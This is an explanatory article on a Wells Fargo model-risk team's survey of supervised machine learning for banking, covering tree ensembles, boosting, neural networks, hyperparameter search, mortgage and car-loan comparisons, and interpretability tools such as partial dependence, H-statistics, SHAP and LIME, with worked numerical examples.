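# "Supervised Machine Learning Techniques: An Overview with Applications to Banking" (Hu, Sudjianto, Nair and colleagues, 2021)

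## The article, its authors and its readers

"Supervised Machine Learning Techniques: An Overview with Applications to Banking" is a survey article for readers trained in statistics. It explains the main methods of supervised machine learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past cases and applies it to new ones, and illustrates them with data from a bank. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), who worked in the model risk group of the American bank Wells Fargo, posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 28 July 2020. *International Statistical Review* published a journal version in 2021 (volume 89, issue 3, pages 573–604).

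Hu and colleagues begin with the tasks of machine learning, then describe two ways of combining decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. A random forest averages many deep trees. Gradient boosting adds up small trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. The survey then covers feedforward neural networks, which are layers of simple units whose weights the computer adjusts to the data. Next, Hu and colleagues discuss hyperparameters, the settings an analyst chooses before fitting, such as the depth of a tree, and interpretability, or how to find out what a fitted model does with its inputs. The article ends with a comparison of the methods.

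arXiv has only one version of the preprint, so it doesn't show what changed before journal publication, but the two abstracts suggest some of the differences. For the journal version, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021) promised an "extensive discussion" of tuning, called interpretability an important topic in regulated industries, and added some remarks on using the methods in practice. The preprint's abstract also refers to "examples" from credit risk, while the journal's describes a single application used throughout the text. Numbers in the preprint may therefore differ from the printed ones.

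### Who wrote it, and what a model risk group does

Seven people in Corporate Model Risk at Wells Fargo wrote the preprint: Linwei Hu, Jie Chen, Joel Vaughan, Hanyu Yang, Kelly Wang, Agus Sudjianto and Vijayan Nair. They thanked Soroush Aramideh, who became a co-author on the journal version. They also stated that they were not speaking for the bank.

According to the University of Michigan, Nair, the corresponding author, spent fifteen years at Bell Laboratories and twenty-four as a professor of statistics at Michigan before joining Wells Fargo in 2017, where he led a research and development group until 2025. From 2013 to 2015 he was president of the International Statistical Institute, whose journal is *International Statistical Review*. Given this background, it is not surprising that the survey went to a journal for statisticians rather than one for bankers or computer scientists.

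Sudjianto ran model risk for all of Wells Fargo and chaired its Model Risk Committee, according to the bank's one-page biography, *Agus Sudjianto* (2018). He had done similar work at Lloyds Banking Group in Britain and held a senior risk post at Bank of America. Before going into banking, he managed product design in Ford's powertrain division.

Banks use models for more tasks than outsiders may expect. *Workshop on Machine Learning and Application* (Nair, Bhattacharyya and Singh, 2023) lists models that forecast losses on mortgages and credit cards, score credit, support marketing, predict deposits and withdrawals, detect fraud and money laundering, and check that the bank treats customers fairly. Any of these models can be wrong or misused, and model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on such a model. US supervisors stress misuse as well as error in the Federal Reserve's *Revised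 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They point out that a sound model with accurate output can still carry high risk if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose.

A model risk group employs people to find such faults. The supervisors' term for the work is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get a model changed. They examine how the developers built the model, compare its predictions with what later happened, and go on checking once it is in use. (The 2026 guidance replaced a text of 2011, which was in force when the survey appeared.)

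Reviewers in this position need models that predict well, since a bad loss forecast costs the bank money, but they also need to understand how the models work. Suppose a lender fits a model to loans from years in which house prices only rose, and a recent rise in prices sharply lowers the model's predicted losses. The model could be very accurate for those years, but a reviewer who saw only that record would not know how heavily the predictions depend on house prices, or that they should ask what happens when prices fall.

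### The statistical terms, with one loan example

Supervised learning means fitting a rule that predicts a known outcome from other recorded variables. For example, a lender might have records of ten thousand old mortgages. For each one, it knows whether the borrower defaulted or repaid, and some earlier facts, such as how many payments the borrower had missed in the past year and how large the loan was as a percentage of the house's value. These earlier facts are the predictors, which machine learning writers often call "features".

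Logistic regression is the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome. It works with log-odds in place of probabilities. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0. Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so a formula that simply adds up weighted predictors never yields an impossible probability such as 130%. With invented weights, the lender's model might be

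log(p / (1 − p)) = −4 + M + 0.05 × (L − 80),

where M is the number of missed payments and L is the loan as a percentage of the house's value. A borrower with no missed payments and an 80% loan has log-odds of −4, which is a default probability of about 1.8%. With one missed payment and a 100% loan the log-odds rise to −2 and the probability to about 12%.

Logistic regression is attractive because anyone can read the effect of each variable off the formula. Here, each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, whatever the size of the loan. But if a missed payment raises the odds far more when the borrower owes more than the house is worth, the formula can't capture this unless an analyst adds a term for it. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can learn such a pattern without anyone specifying it first.

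That flexibility brings a danger of overfitting, in which a rule reproduces accidents of the old records along with the real pattern. A flexible enough rule could get all ten thousand old mortgages right and still do badly on next year's. Analysts guard against this by testing predictions on held-out data, which they don't use for fitting. Nair and colleagues give a typical division of 60% of the records for fitting, 20% for choosing between settings, and 20% for the final test.

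The survey scores models on held-out loans using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a default) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a lender holds out five loans. Two defaulted, and the model had given them default probabilities of 27% and 5%. Three were repaid, with predicted default probabilities of 12%, 3% and 2%. Of the six possible pairs of a default and a repayment, the model ranks five correctly. The exception is the pair in which the defaulted loan was given 5% and the repaid loan 12%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

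AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. If the lender halved all of those probabilities, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but the forecast of total losses would fall by half. This is acceptable for a bank that wants to know which borrowers are riskiest, but a bank that has to set money aside for losses needs other checks too. Hu and colleagues report AUC without explaining its definition in terms of ranking, presumably because they expected their readers to know it.

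### Breiman's two cultures

Those readers had their own reasons to be wary of machine learning, which the survey addresses early. Its introduction discusses a contrast drawn by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped invent the methods the survey explains. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that takes in predictors and produces outcomes. An analyst may want to predict the outcomes, a goal Breiman called prediction, or to learn how nature connects them to the predictors, which he called information. He described two approaches to these goals.

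Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to what he called the data modelling culture. They assume a form for the relationship between inputs and outputs, such as logistic regression, then estimate its coefficients, check the fit and interpret the result. He placed the other 2% in the algorithmic modelling culture, which treats the relationship as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on held-out data. In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, Brad Efron of Stanford said he thought 2% was far too low for the statisticians around him.

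Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model's mechanism rather than nature's. If the model is a poor imitation, the conclusions may be wrong, and the usual checks may not reveal it. He had simulated a regression problem with seven predictors and a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He also pointed out that many models fit about equally well. There are roughly 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations may come within 1% of the best one's error, each giving a different account of which predictors matter.

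Breiman granted that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and he argued that the more accurate model would also give better information.

One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 predictors of survival. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of held-out patients and a random forest 12.3%. Predicting survival for everyone would have been wrong for 20.6%, so the regression did only slightly better than that. The two methods also ranked the variables differently. Judged by the size of their coefficients, variables 7 and 11 were the most important in the regression, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than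 predicting survival for everyone. Variables 12 and 17 were the most important in the forest, and a forest using either one alone was wrong for only 14.3%. The example is striking but small, since only 32 of the patients died. Efron warned in his reply that it is easy to cheat unintentionally in such comparisons, by picking favourable examples or by putting less effort into the old method than the new.

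The objection most relevant to banks came from the British statistician D. R. Cox. He accepted that a black-box approach may be better when new cases closely resemble the old, and suggested short-term economic forecasting as an example. But he wrote that predictions are often made for conditions quite different from those in the data, and that they then become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. A mortgage model fitted to data from good years and used in a recession has this problem, and testing it on held-out data from the same years would not reveal it.

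Credit scoring was part of the debate from the start. Another reply came from Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the company best known for credit scores. He described a simplified task of estimating the log-odds that a cardholder would avoid severe delinquency over the next six months, using 24 inputs (the monthly bills and payments from the past year). Hoadley agreed with Breiman that a simple logistic regression was the wrong tool. Since the 1960s and 1970s, the company's engineers had instead turned the raw figures into many readable characteristics, such as how often in the last six months a customer was more than two months behind. They had also split customers into segments that turned out to be the leaves of a decision tree. On this account, lenders were practising something like algorithmic modelling decades before the machine learning boom.

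Hu and colleagues use Breiman's contrast to explain to statisticians that machine learning, unlike their usual practice, starts from prediction and puts little emphasis on modeling how the data arose. But they do not ask readers to abandon the statistical approach. They keep both of Breiman's goals, because a bank has to understand its models as well as benefit from their accuracy. The survey's order is still close to Breiman's advice, with the methods and their tuning first and the tools for understanding a fitted model afterwards.

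Others were rereading Breiman at about the same time, some of them critically. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, published in October 2020, Judea Pearl recalled that the paper's emphasis on prediction had made him unhappy when it first came out. He had thought Breiman was struggling to distinguish models that describe data from models of what causes them. In 2021 the journal *Observational Studies* carried several new comments, and Pietraho, in *The two cultures of statistical modeling*, lists one with the subtitle "You Don't Have to Choose Sides". Hu and colleagues had already taken roughly that position because their employer needed both of the approaches Breiman had contrasted.

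### Traces of its use

Nair continued to use the survey for teaching. On 24 March 2023 he presented the first module of a machine learning workshop, prepared with Anwesha Bhattacharyya and Rahul Singh; the university in Pune, India, hosts the slides. The survey is first on the reading list, followed by Breiman's paper. The slides also follow much the same order as the survey, from tree ensembles through neural networks to tuning, and include a mortgage example. Nair's recommendation shows that he still considered the survey a suitable introduction two years after it appeared in print, though it is weak evidence that others valued it.

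Hu and colleagues' survey has few recorded citations. EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, listed five citations of the journal article on a page last updated on 19 March 2025. Its sister catalogue IDEAS, on an undated page, lists one citation of the preprint, in a 2021 working paper on model risk in finance. Both catalogues take their counts from CitEc, a project that works from the economics literature. The counts could easily omit citations in statistics or computer science journals. They would also omit any use of the survey inside banks, where people may read an article closely without publishing anything about it.

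## How the prediction methods work and how well they did

### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree sorts past cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same prediction. Suppose a lender has records of four loans. Two borrowers had missed a payment, and one of them later defaulted. The other three borrowers repaid. To grow a tree, a computer tries every possible split of the records and keeps the one that leaves the groups most uniform. The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome, where p is the share of defaults. The four loans together have a Gini index of 0.375. Splitting them by missed payments gives one group with an index of 0.5 (one default in two loans) and one with an index of 0 (no defaults), so the average falls to 0.25. The computer then splits each group again until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum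 depth. A new borrower's predicted probability of default is the share of defaults in the group they fall into.

Trees capture interactions that a plain logistic regression misses, because after splitting the records by missed payments, the computer can split one branch by loan size and leave the other alone. But trees are unstable, according to *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*. A small change in the records can produce a completely different tree, especially if the tree is deep or the predictors are correlated.

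Averaging reduces this instability. In bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", the computer draws many random samples from the records, with replacement, grows a deep tree on each and averages their predictions. If the trees' errors were independent, averaging 100 trees would cut the variance of the prediction to a hundredth. But the samples overlap, so the trees tend to make the same mistakes. If each of B trees has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

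ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 100 trees, the variance is 0.505, and adding more trees cannot bring it below 0.5.

A random forest also lowers ρ. Each split can use only a small random subset of the predictors, so the trees don't all depend on the same strong ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, the subset size is commonly about the square root of the number of predictors, or seven out of 54. If this lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, the variance of the average falls from 0.505 to 0.208. Each tree gets somewhat worse because the best predictor is often unavailable, but the average usually gets better.

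### Gradient boosting

The same four loans can illustrate gradient boosting. The computer starts by giving each loan a default probability of 0.25, the overall rate, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The residuals, or outcomes minus predictions, are 0.75 for the default and −0.25 for each repaid loan. The computer then fits a tree to these residuals, with one split on missed payments. The average residual is 0.25 among borrowers who had missed a payment and −0.25 among the others. Adding these values to the log-odds, with a step size of 1, gives −0.85 and −1.35, or probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.21. The computer fits the next tree to the residuals of these new predictions.

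The "gradient" in gradient boosting is the slope of the model's error, which the residuals measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual measure of error is log-loss, which is large when a model gives a low probability to what happened. A loan's residual is positive if a small increase in its log-odds would reduce its log-loss, and the size of the residual shows how steep the reduction is. So each tree moves the predictions in the direction that reduces the total error fastest. Analysts usually use steps much smaller than 1, which require more trees but tend to give better predictions. Adding too many trees causes overfitting, which is not the case in a random forest.

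XGBoost, a popular version of gradient boosting, adds a penalty for each tree:

γT + ½λ Σw² + α Σ|w|,

where T is the number of final groups, or leaves, and the w's are the amounts that the leaves add to the log-odds. The first term discourages splits that bring little improvement, and the other two shrink the amounts. Nair and colleagues give the resulting formula for a leaf when α is zero: w = −G/(H + λ). For log-loss, G is the sum of the residuals with the sign reversed, and H is the sum of p(1 − p) over the loans in the leaf.

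In the four-loan example, the leaf containing the default has G = −0.5 and H = 0.375. Without a penalty, w would be 1.33, and the predicted probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.56 based on only two loans. With λ = 1, w is 0.36 and the probability rises only to 0.32. If the leaf held 2,000 loans in the same proportions, the same penalty would make almost no difference.

### Neural networks

Each unit in a feedforward neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer of units. For a yes-or-no outcome, the last unit converts its sum into a probability as logistic regression does, so a network with no layers between input and output is a logistic regression. Adding layers lets the network represent curves and interactions.

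To find the weights, the computer uses backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It runs some cases through the network and compares the predicted probability p with the outcome y, coded as 1 or 0. With log-loss, the rate at which the error changes with a weight in the final unit is (p − y) times the input that the weight multiplies. For earlier layers, the computer applies the chain rule of calculus backwards, reusing the results from the layer that follows. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with other cases.

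### Choosing the settings

An analyst usually chooses hyperparameters by fitting the model with many settings and keeping those that do best on data reserved for this purpose. Each trial requires a complete fit, so it matters which settings the analyst tries.

Hu and colleagues illustrate hyperparameter search with two hyperparameters and nine trials. A grid search combines three values of the first with three values of the second. If the second doesn't matter, the nine fits test only three values of the first. A random search tests nine different values of each but can leave gaps, and in their illustration it misses one corner. Latin hypercube sampling divides each hyperparameter's range into nine strips and places exactly one point in each strip. This spreads out the values of each hyperparameter but not necessarily their combinations, since nine points along a diagonal would also qualify.

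Sequential methods use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Bayesian optimization fits a quick-to-compute statistical model of how performance depends on the settings, then tries the combination with the best prospect of improvement. Hyperband, another sequential method, starts with many short training runs, drops the weakest and spends the remaining time on the others.

### The mortgage test

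Hu and colleagues had data on 15 million mortgage accounts and used the prime segment for their main comparison. The methods predicted whether a loan was "in trouble", which included bankruptcy, payments at least 180 days late, and short sales (where the house sells for less than the borrower owes). They used 54 predictors covering the economy, the loan at its start and its later history.

The benchmark was a logistic regression with six variables that a team of modellers selected: loan-to-value ratio, credit score, delinquency status, unemployment, growth in personal income, and whether the date fell before or after the financial crisis. The team divided loan-to-value ratios and credit scores into bands, so that risk didn't have to change in a straight line with either one. The random forest and XGBoost used all 54 predictors without manual changes.

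On the test data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.799, the random forest 0.852 and XGBoost 0.865. This means the regression wrongly ranked about 20% of pairs made up of one troubled and one healthy loan, the forest 15% and XGBoost 13.5%. The forest's AUC was 6.6% higher than the regression's and XGBoost's was 8.3% higher, though the preprint calls the forest's gain "about a 9% increase". The fall in wrongly ranked pairs, about a quarter for the forest, describes the gain more usefully, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5.

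Hu and colleagues anticipated the objection that this is an "apples-to-oranges comparison", since the regression used six variables and XGBoost used 54. They replied that using all the variables without manual selection is one of the main advantages of machine learning, and that a bank may have several hundred. This is a reasonable defence if the question is whether a bank should replace its old way of building models. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the algorithm, because some of the other 48 variables might have improved the regression too. Testing this would require fitting a regression to all 54 variables, with a penalty to prevent overfitting, or fitting XGBoost to the original six, and the preprint reports neither.

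Later evidence suggests the algorithm alone could make this much difference. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression with CatBoost, another version of gradient boosting, using the same inputs on six loan datasets. When 15% of the loans were defaults, the average AUC was 0.716 for logistic regression and 0.770 for CatBoost, a gap about as large as the one between the bank's regression and its random forest. But the regression in this comparison did not have hand-made bands, which may have made it easier to beat. The gap also depended on how common defaults were. When the researchers removed defaults until they made up only 0.25% of the loans, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 0.689 to 0.683. A large bank would still have thousands of defaults to learn from at that rate, so neither result transfers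 directly to Wells Fargo's mortgages.

A second mortgage test was closer to how a bank would use such a model. Hu and colleagues trained on data from before 2005 and tested on 2005 to 2013, a period that includes the housing crash. Their graph of errors over time shows XGBoost doing better overall, which is some evidence against the worry that flexible models fail when conditions change, but they give no summary number. It is also unclear what happened to the regression's crisis variable, which would have had the same value throughout the training data, so its effect couldn't have been estimated.

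The 2023 workshop slides by Nair and colleagues include another mortgage comparison, with about 5 million observations. Machine learning again had more predictors than logistic regression, 22 compared with eight "carefully selected" ones.

### The transaction test

The preprint's other comparison is fairer. Hu and colleagues used 200,000 time series of customer transactions to predict whether a particular event would occur. Experts had condensed each series into 75 predictors. The random forest and gradient boosting used all 75, and the logistic regression included selected interactions and a lasso penalty, which can set the weights of unhelpful terms to zero. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest.

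On the transactions, machine learning improved AUC by only about 2%. The smaller gain fits the suspicion that extra variables explain part of the mortgage result, but there was also less room for improvement because every method already scored highly. Hu and colleagues say that 2% can be substantial in practice. Machine learning also hadn't removed the need for manual work, as the experts' 75 predictors show.

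One method, a convolutional neural network, used the original transactions as input instead of the experts' predictors. This kind of network applies the same small set of weights along the whole series. It did slightly worse than the tree methods, possibly because the researchers did only limited tuning, but that is still a fairly good result without the experts' predictors.

### Is any method best?

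Hu and colleagues conclude that random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks are all competitive and that "none is universally better than another". They add that XGBoost usually beats random forests by a small margin. They say they did not test feedforward networks extensively because these networks are difficult to tune.

*Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the overview, compared methods on data simulated from 12 known formulas, with 50,000 or 500,000 cases. Neural networks did better when the outcome changed smoothly with the predictors, and XGBoost did better when it had jumps or sharp turns. This makes sense because a tree can reproduce a jump with one split but needs many splits to approximate a slope. Networks also had a clear advantage when the outcome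 depended on weighted sums of many predictors, since a tree splits on only one predictor at a time. Random forests did worst overall, though their AUC was only modestly lower for yes-or-no outcomes.

These simulations used only continuous predictors and had two outcomes that were about equally common, whereas loan data commonly include categories such as loan type and have one outcome that is rarer than the other. Even so, the conclusion in the workshop slides that XGBoost and neural networks are competitive and both outperform random forests is based on this study. A table in the same slides, however, describes boosting as "often" better than neural networks.

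Results on real data also shifted in favour of neural networks. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets. CatBoost came first when they tuned each model in the usual way, by keeping its best settings. When they combined several tuned versions of each model, neural networks took the lead on average. Combining different kinds of models worked better still, and they called the contest between boosted trees and deep learning "a false dichotomy".

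By then a newer kind of network was outperforming other methods on small datasets. Developers train these models in advance on a huge number of tables, mostly artificial ones. A bank then supplies its past loans and its new ones, and the model predicts the outcomes of the new ones in one pass, with no tuning and no change to its weights. The best-known family is TabPFN, from Prior Labs.

TabPFN-3's gains over boosting in credit risk are consistent but small. Across 14 default datasets, Baesens and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.764 for TabPFN-3 and 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the conventional methods, even though they had tuned only CatBoost. The advantage was greater with less data. In a separate test, the scores were 0.700 and 0.677 with 750 loans, and 0.763 and 0.754 with 30,000. TabPFN-3 also predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average,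 whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. Underpredicting defaults in this way doesn't affect AUC but would distort a forecast of losses.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. Some of its tests require predictions for later dates, or for groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Pretrained models were competitive with up to 100,000 training cases, but tuned trees and ordinary neural networks beat them on larger datasets and on new groups. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops pretrained models, so the unfavourable part of this result is more convincing.

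The pretrained models have improved since. In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its model ranked first on TabArena and on BeyondArena overall. By November, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), Kumo-Tabular ranked first on the 103 BeyondArena datasets with random test splits, and Seldon came second. Seldon's rating implies it would beat XGBoost with default settings about 95% of the time.

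But Prior Labs also found that combinations of tuned conventional networks still did better on large datasets and on data from later dates or new groups. TabPFN-3.5 accepts at most a million training cases, far fewer than the 15 million accounts Hu and colleagues started with. Their methods have therefore held up better for a large mortgage portfolio than for a small or new one, where a pretrained model would now be the obvious thing to try first.

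## How the article looks inside a fitted model

A boosted model may contain hundreds of small trees, and reading them one by one would explain very little. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* therefore describes several post-hoc explanation tools, which an analyst applies after fitting the model. Most of them vary the inputs and record how the predictions change.

Hu and colleagues demonstrate these tools on 2.5 million car loans. They use XGBoost and a random forest to predict charge-off, defined as a loan being 120 days past due. The predictors include the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the change in unemployment. The most instructive results involve two other predictors: how many months behind the borrower was at the "snapshot" (the date when the bank makes its prediction) and how many months have passed since.

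### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a fitted model depends on one predictor. The analyst shuffles that predictor's values among the loans, leaves the other data unchanged and runs the model again. If the predictor is the credit score, each loan now has another borrower's score, which doesn't help predict that loan's outcome. If the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the credit score's importance is 0.10. A very small change in AUC would mean that the model made little use of the credit score.

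On the car loans, XGBoost and the random forest shared eight of their top ten predictors and ranked the top four in the same order. XGBoost gave most of the importance to a few predictors, while the forest spread it more evenly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the forest's random subsets of predictors, which let weaker predictors substitute for stronger ones. A predictor's importance score therefore depends partly on the method, even on the same data.

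The scores come without p-values or cut-offs, so an analyst has to judge from experience whether the top predictors make sense. The ranking can also help check a regression built by hand. If a predictor near the top is missing from the regression, the modellers may have overlooked it.

### Partial dependence plots

Importance scores don't show whether a predictor raises or lowers the risk. A partial dependence plot does, by tracing the model's average prediction as one predictor takes successive values. For months since the snapshot, the analyst sets every loan to one month and averages the predictions, then sets every loan to two months, and so on. For predictor j and value a, the height of the curve is

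PDⱼ(a) = (1/N) Σ f(a, x₋ⱼ,ᵢ),

where f is the fitted model, the sum runs over the N loans, and x₋ⱼ,ᵢ stands for the other predictors of loan i at their recorded values.

Hu and colleagues used these curves to check the bank's logistic regression for the same loans. For one predictor, the developers had used a line with bends, and XGBoost's curve was reasonably close to it. For another, they had used a straight line, but XGBoost's curve fell at first and then rose once the predictor was above zero. A straight line can't fit both the fall and the rise, so the regression was probably misjudging some of the loans. This use of machine learning is modest but practical, because the bank could correct the regression without replacing it.

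A partial dependence plot can also hide an effect. Suppose a model's prediction is x₁x₂, where the two predictors are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Raising x₁ increases the prediction for half the cases and lowers it for the other half. The plot averages these effects, so its curve for x₁ is flat even though x₁ affects the prediction in every case. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each case. Here half the curves would slope up and half down.

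Hu and colleagues add that curves from tree models can be jagged, which sometimes masks the underlying pattern. They also advise caution at the ends of a curve, where there are usually few loans.

### Interactions and the H-statistic

Hu and colleagues looked for an interaction, in which one predictor's effect depends on another's value, by drawing the curve for months since the snapshot twice, once for borrowers two months behind at the snapshot and once for borrowers three months behind. Parallel curves would mean no interaction. The curves were largely parallel later on but differed at the start. The risk of charge-off peaked one month after the snapshot for borrowers three months behind and two months after it for those two months behind.

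The definition of charge-off explains both peaks. A loan reaches charge-off at 120 days, or about four months, so a borrower who stops paying gets there in one more month if already three months behind, and in two if two months behind. XGBoost learned this rule from the data without anyone specifying it. A regression that only added up a separate effect for each predictor would put the peak in the same month for both groups.

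The H-statistic reduces such a comparison to one number. After shifting each partial dependence function so that its average is zero, the analyst calculates

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²,

where PDⱼₖ is the average prediction with both predictors set at once. The numerator is zero if the two effects simply add up.

In the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, again with independent predictors of +1 or −1, the separate partial dependence functions are x₁ and x₂, and the joint one is f itself. Subtracting the separate functions from the joint one leaves x₁x₂, whose square is always 1. The four possible values of f are 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the average of f² is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. This gives H² = 1/3 and H ≈ 0.58.

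Among the car-loan predictors in the preprint's table, the largest H was 0.535, for months since the snapshot and months behind. Since H is a square root, this means that the interaction accounts for about 29% of the variation in the joint function. Months since the snapshot also had an H of 0.419 with the loan-to-value ratio and 0.248 with the remaining term, and every other pair in the table was below 0.1. (The preprint's caption labels the table as mortgage data, but its variables are those of the car loans.)

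H can be misleading when neither predictor matters much. If f in the example were a thousand times smaller, H would still be 0.58, but the interaction would be negligible. Analysts therefore often use the numerator alone. H also has no critical value above which it indicates a real interaction, so Hu and colleagues recommend looking at the two-predictor plots as well.

### SHAP and LIME

A bank may also need to explain a single prediction, for instance to tell an applicant why it refused credit. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between that prediction and the average one and divides it among the predictors. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its players.

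Suppose the average predicted risk is 4%, and a borrower who is two months behind and owes more than the car is worth has a predicted risk of 30%. Given only the missed payments, the model would predict 20%, and given only the loan-to-value ratio, it would predict 6%. If the missed payments are considered first, they add 16 percentage points and the ratio then adds 10. In the opposite order, the ratio adds 2 points and the missed payments add 24. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders, which is 20 points for the missed payments and 6 for the ratio. These add up to the 26-point difference between the borrower's predicted risk and the average.

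With many predictors, there are too many orders to try, but TreeSHAP computes the exact values efficiently for models made of trees. This is one reason *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, calls tables of data SHAP's "strongest fit".

Hu and colleagues explain SHAP by analogy with a linear model, in which a predictor's contribution is its weight times its value. The analogy omits the predictor's average. When the predictors are independent, the SHAP contribution in a linear model is the weight times the difference between the value and that average, as a derivation in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) confirms.

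Measuring a feature's contribution relative to the average can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each point of credit score lowers the log-odds of default by 0.01, the average score is 720 and an applicant has 700. Weight times value gives −7, which suggests the score strongly favours the applicant. SHAP gives −0.01 × (700 − 720) = +0.2, which counts slightly against the applicant because the score is below average.

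In LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the analyst invents cases similar to the applicant's, gets the model's predictions for them and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions. The simple model's weights show how the prediction changes for similar cases, but not necessarily for more distant ones. If the predicted risk jumps at three missed payments and the applicant has missed none, LIME may show that missed payments have no effect.

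LIME also requires a new simple model for every applicant. Four of the preprint's authors had developed an alternative that needs far fewer models. It divides the cases into groups with a tree, then fits one simple model to the complex model's predictions in each group.

### When predictors are correlated

Hu and colleagues warn that permutation importance, partial dependence plots and the H-statistic can all be unreliable when predictors are correlated, because these tools combine values that rarely or never occur together. Suppose a bank makes only 60-month car loans. Half are 10 months old with 50 months left, and half are 50 months old with 10 left. To calculate the point at 50 on a partial dependence plot for months left, an analyst sets every loan to 50 months left, which turns the older loans into 100-month loans. The bank has never made a 100-month loan, so its data can't show how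 risky one would be.

Model A predicts a 10% risk for loans less than 30 months old and 2% for older ones, while model B predicts 10% for loans with more than 30 months left and 2% for the rest. The two models agree on every loan the bank has made. But the partial dependence curve for months left is flat at 6% for model A and rises from 2% to 10% for model B, and the permutation importance of months left is zero for A and positive for B. These results describe both models correctly, but they differ only because the methods use combinations of age and months left that no real loan has.

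The car-loan data include both the loan's age and the months remaining, as well as two versions of the loan-to-value ratio. Hu and colleagues don't report how strongly these are correlated. Their finding about the two peaks is probably safer, because the number of months since the snapshot is how far ahead the bank is predicting, and changing it should mostly produce loans that could exist.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested the problem on simulated data. The outcome was a weighted sum of predictors plus a little noise, and five of the predictors had equal weights. When all the predictors were independent, those five had equal permutation importance. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a predictor with a 20% larger weight, while linear regression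 kept the right order.

A second simulation suggests why forests go wrong. Only x₁ affected the outcome, but x₂ was so closely correlated with x₁ that some trees split on x₂ instead. The forest effectively averaged models like A and B. In regions without data, changing x₂ alone changed the forest's prediction, so x₂ appeared to affect the outcome.

*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* suggests first checking the correlations between predictors, before drawing any plots. Individual curves can then show where a partial dependence plot extrapolates beyond the data. An analyst can also remove one of two highly correlated predictors, or use clustering to reduce the correlation, and then refit the model.

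Another option is an accumulated local effects plot. The analyst cuts the predictor's range into short intervals and, using only the loans in each interval, calculates the average change in the prediction from one end to the other. The analyst then adds up these averages across intervals. No loan moves far from its recorded value. But the plot wouldn't settle the disagreement between models A and B, since the curve for months left would still be flat for one and rise for the other.

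Hooker and Mentch prefer to refit the model without the predictor and measure how much accuracy it loses. This avoids impossible cases but takes more computing, which is why the title of the journal version, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, includes the phrase "there is no free variable importance". Refitting also measures only what a predictor adds to the others. In the 60-month loan example, a bank could drop either age or months left without losing any accuracy, so both would have an importance of zero, even though dropping both would make the model useless. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest removing correlated predictors in pairs as well.

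SHAP has the same weakness, although the preprint doesn't repeat the warning there. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an example in a set of Boston house prices. For a house with a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, SHAP attributed a contribution of 448 to the property tax rate. The calculation had used unrealistic combinations of feature values, some of which produced predictions as low as −1,000.

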